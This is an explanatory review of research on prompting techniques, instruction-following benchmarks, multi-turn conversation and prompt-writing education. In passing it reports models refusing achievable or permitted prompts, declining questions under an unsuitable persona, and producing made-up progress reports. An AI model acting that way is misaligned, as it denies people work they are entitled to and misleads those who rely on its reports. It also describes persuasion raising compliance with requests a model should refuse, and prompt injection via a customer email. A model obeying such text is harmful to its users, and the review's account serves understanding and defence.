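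Liu and Chu found that language models' internal representations of prompts with the same meaning moved apart from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier, representations of pictures of the same kind of object instead moved closer together through most of the network. When Liu and Chu forced the distance between prompts to zero at a chosen layer, the language model became less sensitive to wording. They also found that the template around a question usually affected the model's raw output scores more than the question itself did.

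The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high upper limit allows a large change without causing one. The approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and their main finding is that the distances become large. They scaled the image representations to a common length, but the distance of 70 is unscaled, so some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. None of their models had more than 4 billion parameters.

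### Training sensitivity away

A developer can try to make a model less sensitive to wording by fine-tuning it on many phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh tested ways of doing this on four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular phrasings combined with particular examples. A phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another, and few were best or worst throughout. This limits what a prompter can gain by searching for one ideal wording.

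Training on several phrasings has its own problem, because their effects can conflict. Each phrasing produces a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. If three phrasings would change a weight by +4, +2 and −3, ordinary training averages these to +1, so the changes mostly cancel out. Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, discards very small changes and those that oppose the majority, which leaves an average of +3 in this example. The second, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then resolves conflicts the same way.

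When Sadrieh updated all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many phrasings raised accuracy more but did not reliably make individual answers more consistent. Methods that explicitly reward a model for treating paraphrases alike did not carry over well to data unlike the training data. Even the best result leaves about half of the variance, and people who use a commercial model through a chat window can't retrain it.

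### More specific prompts

Users can make their prompts more specific. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the Bayesian account) had a model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and a third scored the answers out of 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across wordings. Each extra point of standard deviation in an instruction's scores went with an average about 1.1 points lower, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variance in the averages.

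They call this a scaling law, but some of it follows from the upper limit on scores, since scores that average 98 out of 100 have little room to vary. Easy tasks would also produce high and steady scores however people worded the instructions. Some of the rewrites changed the meaning by adding vagueness or irrelevant background.

Their second experiment, which is more useful to a prompter, tested an agent that rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions, such as a request for a step-by-step derivation. On programming tasks, variation in the scores fell by 40.7% and the average did not drop. In one example, "Check the inputs" becomes "Validate function parameters". The original could mean checking the data's type or checking whether the values make sense, and a human programmer might have asked which. So some of the improvement probably came from adding a requirement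 that the original prompt had left out.

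## Do the well-known prompting techniques still help?

Courses on prompting teach a handful of named techniques: asking the model to think step by step, telling it to act as an expert, being polite to it, threatening it or offering it a tip, and showing it worked examples. People recommend these for almost any question, which is a much broader claim than saying that a particular wording works for a particular prompt.

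Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has tested most of the well-known prompting techniques in a series called Prompting Science. Its four reports cover politeness, step-by-step reasoning, tips and threats, and expert personas.

### When a question counts as solved

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, the difficult science test mentioned above. Both models were OpenAI models from the summer of 2024 without a built-in reasoning stage. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt.

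Testing a model on the same question 100 times requires a rule for when the question counts as solved. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of being right every time. Some common benchmarks require only one right answer. Meincke and colleagues used three stricter standards: right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51.

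The choice can determine whether a technique seems to work. The table shows roughly how many questions GPT-4o solved with and without an instruction on how to format its answer.

| Standard | With the format line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 runs | 30% | 22% |
| Right in at least 90 | 36% | 30% |
| Right in at least 51 | 47% | 46% |

The line made GPT-4o more consistent but hardly changed how many questions the model usually got right. Someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer would gain almost nothing from it.

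Meincke and colleagues note that GPT-4o's 30% at the strictest standard was not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because the 25% assumes a guesser who picks one option per question and repeats it in all 100 runs. Someone who guessed afresh in each run would have almost no chance of meeting that standard on even one question.

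### Politeness, tips and threats

One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "please" on one question, and 63 points more often with the order on another.

These swings mostly cancel out in the average. The gains on the ten questions where "please" helped most add up to about 3.2 questions, and the losses on the ten where it hurt most add up to about 4.0. The net loss is 0.8 of a question out of 198, or 0.4 of a percentage point.

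Across the whole test, only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts was statistically significant. At the 51-run standard, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please". GPT-4o scored 4 points lower with it, so the results don't support a general rule about politeness.

According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, offering a model a tip or threatening it also didn't significantly improve results on hard benchmarks. Results on individual questions again varied dramatically, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question.

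This may be how such tricks became popular. Someone who adds a threat to a prompt and gets a better answer to one hard question may well have found something that works on that question, but they have learned very little about the next one, where the threat could just as easily make the answer worse.

Social pressure can affect whether a model complies with a request, though. In another study, Wharton Generative AI Labs used persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, to ask GPT-4o-mini for things it should refuse. It complied 72.0% of the time, against 33.3% without them. Persuasion probably worked here because the model could already do what the researchers asked and only its training to refuse stood in the way, which isn't the case with a physics question.

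### Thinking step by step

Step-by-step prompting has a better rationale, since the model can build on each step it writes. But the benefit was uneven even with early models. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain on tests of abstract reasoning. GPT-3.5 improved on two tests where GPT-4 did not, and every model did worse on a third.

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions that asked GPT-4 for a score. Sometimes GPT-4 gave the score before the reasons, so the reasons could not affect the score. Even when the researchers required the reasons first, GPT-4's scores matched people's judgements less well than when they didn't ask for reasoning.

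Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its second report, Wharton Generative AI Labs tested the instruction to think step by step on both reasoning models and models without this training. The models without it improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer to answer.

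A simple formula shows why the benefit shrinks:

gain from the instruction = share of questions the model would answer without reasoning × improvement from reasoning

Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the model would skip it on 60% of questions, telling it to always reason adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points. If training cuts that to 5%, the same instruction adds 1.5 points. Reasoning is just as useful, but the model now usually does it without being told.

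Anthropic's advice has changed accordingly. Its *Let Claude think (chain of thought prompting) to increase performance*, which was online in September 2025, suggested at its simplest adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt, and in more elaborate versions spelling out the steps. For models with a built-in reasoning stage, Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* recommended first asking the model in general terms to think hard, and giving detailed steps only if that failed, because the model might find a better approach than a person would prescribe. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also reserves explicit steps for when the first attempt disappoints.

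One sample prompt in *Extended thinking tips* asked the model to "show your complete reasoning". *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to current models, now warns that several of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* explains that safety filters on that model screen for attempts to extract its thinking. The change therefore reflects company policy and isn't evidence that written reasoning makes answers worse. Anthropic still suggests asking for written reasoning when a model's built-in thinking is switched off.

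Users of the newest models control the amount of reasoning mainly through a setting called effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, so users can't run it without reasoning, which is the mode that "think step by step" was invented to improve.

### Expert personas

For the fourth Wharton report, researchers told six models to answer as an expert in the subject, an expert in something else, a layperson or a child. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes the results on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 similarly demanding ones, in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, and matching the persona to the subject, such as using a "physics expert" for physics questions, made little difference. The few gains were small and limited to particular models.

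Some personas made results worse, however. Asking models to answer as a toddler would lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Models assigned the wrong expert role sometimes declined to answer because they supposedly lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

Personas can hurt more easily than they help, probably because playing a part can make a model leave out knowledge it has, while calling it a physicist does not teach it any physics. A persona may have helped more with a model like the original GPT-3, which was not trained to give the best answer it could. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected a lot from personas when language models first came out, but "it matters less today".

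He also called them "still immensely useful" for shaping how a response sounds. Anthropic still recommends giving Claude a role to shape its behaviour and tone, which doesn't conflict with the Wharton results. If the shop manager asks for a letter from "a patient assistant who writes to elderly customers", she will probably get a kinder letter, but she still has to check the amount on the invoice.

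Beginners are unlikely to hear about this distinction. In 2024, Android Authority's *Unlock Gemini's full potential* reported that Google's handbook for business users built prompts from a persona, a task, context and a format. Grow with Google's *Prompting best practices* (2026) teaches the same four parts, although only the task, context and format give the model information about the job.

### Worked examples

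The case for worked examples rests on older experiments, such as the GPT-3 trivia test, and on the companies' own advice, because none of the four Wharton reports is about them. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, an undated general guide, recommends always including examples and suggests that clear ones can replace instructions. It also warns that the model may copy the examples too closely if there are too many.

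Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. But in July 2026 it reported that examples of how to use a tool now hold its newest models back by steering them towards a narrow range of approaches. It recommends designing the tool so that its use is obvious. For instance, a to-do list tool can accept only "pending", "in progress" and "completed" as a task's status.

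Both pieces of advice can be right, because a model may copy more from an example than its author intended. Suppose the manager includes three replies to customers to show how short they should be, and all three offer a refund. The model may write replies of the right length but also offer a refund to someone who only asked about opening hours. This copying is useful when every output should look alike, but it is a problem when the model could have found a better way on its own.

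### Other advice that has changed

Developers using Claude often wrote the first few words of its reply themselves, for instance to force a particular format. From the Claude 4.6 models onwards, a request that ends this way returns an error. Anthropic says plain instructions can now do most of what this technique did, and it offers a separate feature that restricts output to a fixed structure.

Developers also used capital letters to emphasize instructions, as in "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did, so this emphasis can make them use the tool when they shouldn't. Anthropic now suggests "Use this tool when...". Earlier models also sometimes needed to see an instruction twice, but the newest ones don't, so Anthropic has removed repeated instructions from Claude Code.

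In these cases the old technique made up for a weakness, and it overcorrected once training had fixed that weakness. The same thing can happen between models of the same generation. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to check their work before they finish, but advises deleting that request for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may spend too long checking if asked to.

Google has made a similar change. Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide* quotes its advice to keep prompts concise, because Gemini 3 may "over-analyze" elaborate techniques meant for older models. Anthropic warns that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse. But Claude Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus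 5*.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 contains no advice on personas, step-by-step prompting or worked examples. It mostly covers when the model should ask a question, which instructions take priority, how it should write, and how much testing a change needs. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, so OpenAI provides sample instructions telling it to carry on without asking. *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*, an unsigned news item, reports that for that earlier model OpenAI was already advising developers to specify exactly which sections they wanted and to tell the model not to stop too soon.

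These guides are weaker evidence than the Wharton experiments because the companies rarely publish the figures behind a recommendation, though they know their models well and can test them on a large scale. Even so, some specific instructions seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic reports that telling Claude Fable 5 to check each progress claim against the results of its work nearly eliminated made-up status reports in the company's tests.

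### Advice that has lasted

The companies still recommend saying clearly what you want and giving the model the background it needs. Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse the model. It also recommends explaining the reason for a rule, because a model told that software will read its reply aloud can infer more than one told only never to use an ellipsis. For research tasks, Anthropic advises stating what would count as a successful answer.

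In one of Google's examples, a user asks how to fix a router whose yellow light is blinking slowly. The model gives generic advice until the user adds the troubleshooting guide to the prompt, and then it tells them to check the cable. Telling the model it was a network expert would not have given it the meaning of the light on that router.

This suggests that giving a model context is likely to stay useful longer than telling it to reason before it answers or to check its work. Developers can train a model to do both of those things, because nearly every user benefits. The manager will still have to say in the prompt that the shop keeps its inactive customers on file, because developers can't train a model to know that about one particular shop.

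## How reliably do models follow detailed instructions?

Suppose the shop manager writes ten rules for the letters her agent sends to customers, such as staying under 150 words, giving the order number in the first line, and never promising a refund. Instruction following is the degree to which an output meets the constraints stated in the prompt, so it covers these ten rules but not any she forgot to write down. She needs to know how often a letter will meet all ten.

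### Scoring per rule or per prompt

Most tests use rules that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of rule, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. It uses such rules because human raters are slow and expensive, and a model used as a judge can be biased.

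IFEval produces four scores, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages into one. It measures the share of individual rules a model followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every rule, and scores each both strictly and loosely. Loose scoring doesn't penalize a model for things like adding the opening line "Here is your letter".

Measuring compliance by rule can give a very different result from measuring it by prompt. If an agent writes ten letters, each subject to ten rules, and six of the letters break one rule each, it has followed the rules 94% of the time, but only 40% of the letters are fully correct.

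IFEval is now too easy to separate good models. Its prompts contain only 1.5 rules on average, according to *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025). By 2025 some models with just 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers had trained their models on the same few types of rule. The paper introduces IFBench, which adds 58 new types of rule to 300 requests taken from real conversations. One rule, for example, requires the response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

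Scores have risen since then, but unevenly. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, reported results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general ranking. Grok 4.3 leads a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, only 0.4 points above the best score in May.

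Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers focus mostly on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. A high general ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow ten rules. The evidence is also less direct than it used to be, because the version of the general index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* no longer includes IFBench.

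### How small failure rates add up

If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking the others, then it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate on each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 50 rules | All of 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would break at least one rule in nearly two thirds of its answers if it had a hundred rules to follow.

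The assumption that failures are independent matters a lot here. If the same model's failures always occurred together, it would follow all hundred rules 99% of the time. If they never did, every answer could break exactly one rule, and none would be fully correct.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often models follow every rule in a prompt as the number of rules grows. She gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types, and checked each rule with a program. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5 did best, but the share of prompts on which it followed every rule fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six, and 12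 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different rules within an answer were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two rules always fail together. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on the sentence count.

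Her averages seem to contradict this. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 0.407 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. Averaging over very different models can explain much of the gap. If one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another follows none, their average per rule is 40%. But the better model follows all eight rules 17% of the time, so the average for following all eight is about 8%.

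Some failures also have little to do with keeping track of rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the achievable prompts they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the tokens it needed for the answer. Her figures therefore understate what some models can do with a higher output limit.

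### Five thousand keywords, but not seven rules

Models look far better on a test with much longer lists. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test in 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, first confirmed that three of the original models still behaved much as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer, using words from a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, after Arize had removed words that triggered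 the model's safety filter. GPT-5.5 included 99% at 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000.

This is a blog post based on few runs, including only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits about fifty. With longer lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the report was impractical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

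GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words but fails more than half the time when given seven of Vasileva's rules. This is probably because a required word can go anywhere in the report and still counts whatever the model writes later, while a rule about the number of sentences depends on the whole text. In Vasileva's test, models got the number of sentences right 100% of the time when that was the only rule, but 54% of the time across prompts of all sizes. For avoiding a particular word, the figures were 98% and 90%. With each added rule, accuracy on structural rules, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, fell twice as fast as accuracy on rules about words and letters. Arize warns that its result does not prove models will follow every kind of instruction in a long list.

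The mix of rules may also explain why Claude Opus 4.7 came second in Vasileva's test but far behind the leaders on IFBench. The manager would learn more from twenty test letters under her own rules than from either ranking.

The order of the rules seems to matter mainly in long lists. In the original IFScale test, models followed earlier instructions more often. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that this bias was strongest at 150 to 200 instructions and faded in the longest lists, where models left out required words from every part of the list. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with up to twelve rules. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was better at including words from early in a list, while Llama 3 8B was better with later ones, so putting the most important rule first won't help with every model.

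In Kutomanov's own test, every rule is the same simple task, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules don't differ in difficulty. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, could handle about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only about 18, so how often a rule applies matters as well as how many rules there are.

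Extra rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. Kutomanov cites a 2026 study by Mittal that combined format rules with tasks of increasing difficulty. In one case, a format rule cut a model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%. Harder tasks also made models break more of the rules, especially those about how the answer should end.

### Instructions written for agents

The instructions companies write for agents are longer and less tidy than the ones in these tests. Qi and colleagues collected the system prompts of 50 agent applications, including the coding tool Cursor, and combined them with user requests to make 707 instructions. These instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each. Many of the rules apply only under certain conditions or specify which tools the agent may use.

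The best model, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of the rules. No model followed all the rules in more than 27.2% of the instructions, and almost no answers to instructions longer than 6,000 words were fully correct. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but only 58.5% in this test.

Most of o1-mini's failures must have fallen on a limited set of hard instructions. If it had failed evenly and independently, it would have followed all 11.9 rules only about 0.2% of the time, but it did so 26.9% of the time. A manager with an easy prompt might therefore see hardly any problems, while one with a long prompt full of exceptions might see them in every answer.

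Conditional rules were especially hard. GPT-4o followed 35.1% of them, compared with 58.0% of plainly stated rules. Qi and colleagues took the rules that models had failed and removed the condition, so that "if the customer is a business, add the tax number" would become "add the tax number". The model then succeeded in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that in those cases it had misjudged whether the condition applied. Models did much better with rules shown through examples, and GPT-4o followed 80.8% of those.

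All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer results are mixed, partly because the tests differ. Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the tasks in AdvancedIF, a set of expert-written dialogues in which an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Vasileva cites CCTU, a 2026 test of tool use in which no model completed more than 20% of the tasks while following all the constraints.

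Scoring methods may explain part of this difference. AdvancedIF uses a model as the judge, and model judges can overestimate success. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by Harada and colleagues, gave models up to ten rules at once. According to Kutomanov, a judge model put the success rate with ten rules at 65.7%, while a program that checked the same kind of rules put it at 21.3%. AgentIF also uses GPT-4o to judge rules that a program cannot check, so its low scores may still be too high.

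Mistakes matter more when an agent builds on its own work. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) points out that a violation at one step can spread and grow through later steps. If an agent files a letter under the wrong order number, every later letter about that order may repeat the mistake.

### Long conversations

People often give instructions a piece at a time. The manager might ask for an apology letter, then mention that snow delayed the parcel, and then add that the customer has already received a voucher. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the result. They took complete requests from existing tests, for tasks such as writing code or database queries, and split each into a series of short messages containing the same information. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before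 a boy is ready for a snowball fight. The user then says in later messages that the boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every fifteen minutes.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, the average score was 65%, compared with 90% when the models received the whole request at once. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is larger than the drop between these two scores and may be an average of the losses on separate tasks. The models did worse even when the user sent only two messages.

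The models could still do the tasks, as their best results fell only slightly, but the gap between their best and worst results on the same task grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess missing details, offer a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when new information contradicted it. The simulated users always supplied everything the model needed eventually, so conversations with real people may go worse.

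Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models do worse because they misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lack ability. They report that a method designed to reduce these misunderstandings recovered some of the lost performance in a range of models. This explanation is compatible with the earlier results, since a model that guesses too early has misjudged what the user wants at that point.

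Models also gradually stop following rules they were given at the start. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test that covers 50-turn conversations. Accuracy on a single rule, such as a limit on length, fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several rules at once, it fell by more than 38%. Long conversations are therefore still a problem, but SEQUOR can't show whether newer models have narrowed the 25-point gap that Laban and Hayashi found when users reveal a task bit by bit, because it tests whether models keep following rules they already have.

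### When instructions conflict

Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts with contradictory rules, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to include the required word and break the ban on the letter, although the user had not said which mattered more.

Conflicts are more serious when the instructions come from different people. The bank in an earlier example tells its assistant to give no investment advice, but a customer may ask for some. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. It proposes training models to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, the same year.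 That version ranked the company's rules first, then the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally text from tools.

This ranking is also a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions in untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, change what the model does. If a customer sends an email telling the agent to cancel every open order, the agent should treat that sentence as part of the email's content and not follow it.

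A model learns the ranking in training, so the ranking makes it more likely to obey the right person but can't guarantee it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published training method covered more than three or four levels, and proposes one with five. Real systems may need more levels because a company's rules, a department's rules and an employee's request can all conflict.

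Some independent tests measure related abilities. About a quarter of the instructions in AgentIF contain rules about other rules, such as which one takes priority. Models did worst when they had to follow one particular rule and set others aside. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 experiment by Eliav that placed the same list of rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Some models did better with the system prompt and others with the user's message. Neither test set a developer's instruction against a conflicting one from a user, but they give little reason to assume that models will follow a rule just because it is in the system prompt. A later section covers whether a very capable agent might understand a rule and still disobey it.

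### What prompt writers and developers can do

A prompt writer can reduce the number of rules that apply at once. Qi and colleagues suggest splitting a long task into smaller ones, each with its own short instructions. Conditional rules are a good place to start. If the manager's software already knows whether a customer is a business, it can add the rule about tax numbers only to the prompts for businesses, so the model no longer has to judge whether the rule applies.

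She can leave some rules out of the prompt and have software enforce them. A program can print the order number at the top of every letter and reject any letter over 150 words. This gives the model fewer rules to follow, and the program applies its rules every time.

In a long conversation, the simplest remedy is to start again with one message that contains everything. Repeating the rules can also help. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models followed 22.3 percentage points more of the requirements when researchers repeated all of them at the end of a conversation of up to 20 turns. Anthropic has removed repeated instructions from Claude Code, which suggests that its newest models need repetition less, at least in a system prompt. A manager can test whether repetition helps by trying her own rules with and without it.

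Asking for several answers and keeping one that follows every rule helps less than expected, because models tend to repeat the same mistake. Vasileva found that five attempts improved GPT-5.2's results by at most 22 percentage points, whereas the gain would have been 53 if the attempts had failed independently. Asking a model to check and correct its own answer added nothing for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Telling models to plan first had no consistent effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested older models and found that correction raised the instruction-following rate by at most 7 points with two instructions and at most 4 with ten.

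Only the developer can make a model more reliable on each rule or teach it whose instructions take priority. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small open model by rewarding it for each rule that a program confirmed it had followed. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which contains types of rules it had not seen in training. Training on several rules at once worked better than training on one at a time.

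However, the same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, models trained this way tend to prioritise the rule over the recipe, while most models do the opposite. The manager would probably prefer a clear letter of 155 words to a confusing one of 149, but a program that only counts words would reward the confusing one.

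## What do people learn when they learn to prompt?

Tests of instruction following begin with a finished list of rules, but the shop manager has to write her own without being told what she has left out. A few studies, most of them small, have measured whether a lesson, a tutor or months of practice makes people better at this.

### What beginners get wrong

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied whether people with no background in AI could steer a model like GPT-3 by writing prompts, and reported their failures in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt: How Non-AI Experts Try (and Fail) to Design LLM Prompts*. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) drew on that study and others to design a course, which they describe in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* In the research they cite, beginners tend to revise prompts haphazardly, spend time on trivial changes of wording, and test a prompt on too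 few cases.

People also struggle to turn a complaint into an instruction. Someone may dislike that a chatbot never introduced itself, but not think to tell it to start each conversation by saying what it can help with.

These mistakes are easy to make because a model rarely shows that anything is missing. A program with a missing step often stops with an error message, but a language model fills the gap with a guess. A beginner who gets a plausible answer therefore has little reason to look for the gap.

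### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out something the output needs to do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose developer may describe the tone and forbid it to make bookings, but forget to say whether it should mention visas or bad weather. A person asking about one trip can ask again. The omission matters more to the developer, whose prompt has to work for every traveller, and to the manager, whose agent may send letters she never reads.

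To measure the effect of such omissions, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. They checked the outputs against all 20, using programs and a model judge, and people agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time without being told about it. Models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. This is probably because nearly everyone likes a summary, so developers train models to write one, while conditional requirements seldom apply. Someone who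 tries a prompt on three examples will see three good summaries but may not see a case where the model misses a conditional requirement.

Professionals don't always know what to write down either. Some of the 60 requirements came from prompts that companies and developers had published. Models met 65.2% of these even when the prompt left them out, so much of what the developers had written was unnecessary for those models.

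Stating such a requirement can still be worthwhile, because an update may change how a model behaves when the prompt leaves the requirement out. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

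On the other hand, when prompts listed every requirement, the models met each one less often. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. Newer models handle long lists better, so adding a requirement probably does less harm now. Even so, a good prompter has to know the requirements and also judge which ones the model would miss unless told.

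Yang and colleagues wrote their own test prompts and did not study users. Their results show how much harm leaving something out of a prompt does, but not how much ordinary people leave out or whether they can learn to leave out less.

### Teaching people to state requirements

Ma and colleagues tested this directly. Their course, Requirement-Oriented Prompt Engineering (ROPE), teaches people to state what they want completely and correctly, and leaves out tricks such as personas. They analysed the results of 30 people, with an average age of 26, who had little or no background in language models and came from fields such as graphic design, psychology and mechanical engineering. Half, chosen at random, took the ROPE course, and the other half had a standard prompting lesson. Everyone took a 20-minute test before and after 40 minutes of training.

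Each test had two tasks. In one, participants played a customized version of Tic-Tac-Toe or Connect4 (a game in which players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four) and wrote a prompt to get a model to code the same game. In the other, they read conversations with an assistant, such as one called Trip Advisor, and wrote a prompt to reproduce that assistant. Each task had a reference list of requirements. Trip Advisor, for example, had to start its replies with "Tl;dr" (a short summary) and ask follow-up questions. Many requirements were deliberately unusual, so that a model would not meet them by default.

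The score was the average of the percentage of reference requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of wanted features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. Suppose an assistant has ten requirements and a participant states four of them correctly. If GPT-4o's output includes those four and a fifth that she didn't specify, she scores 40% for her requirements and 50% for the output, or 45% overall.

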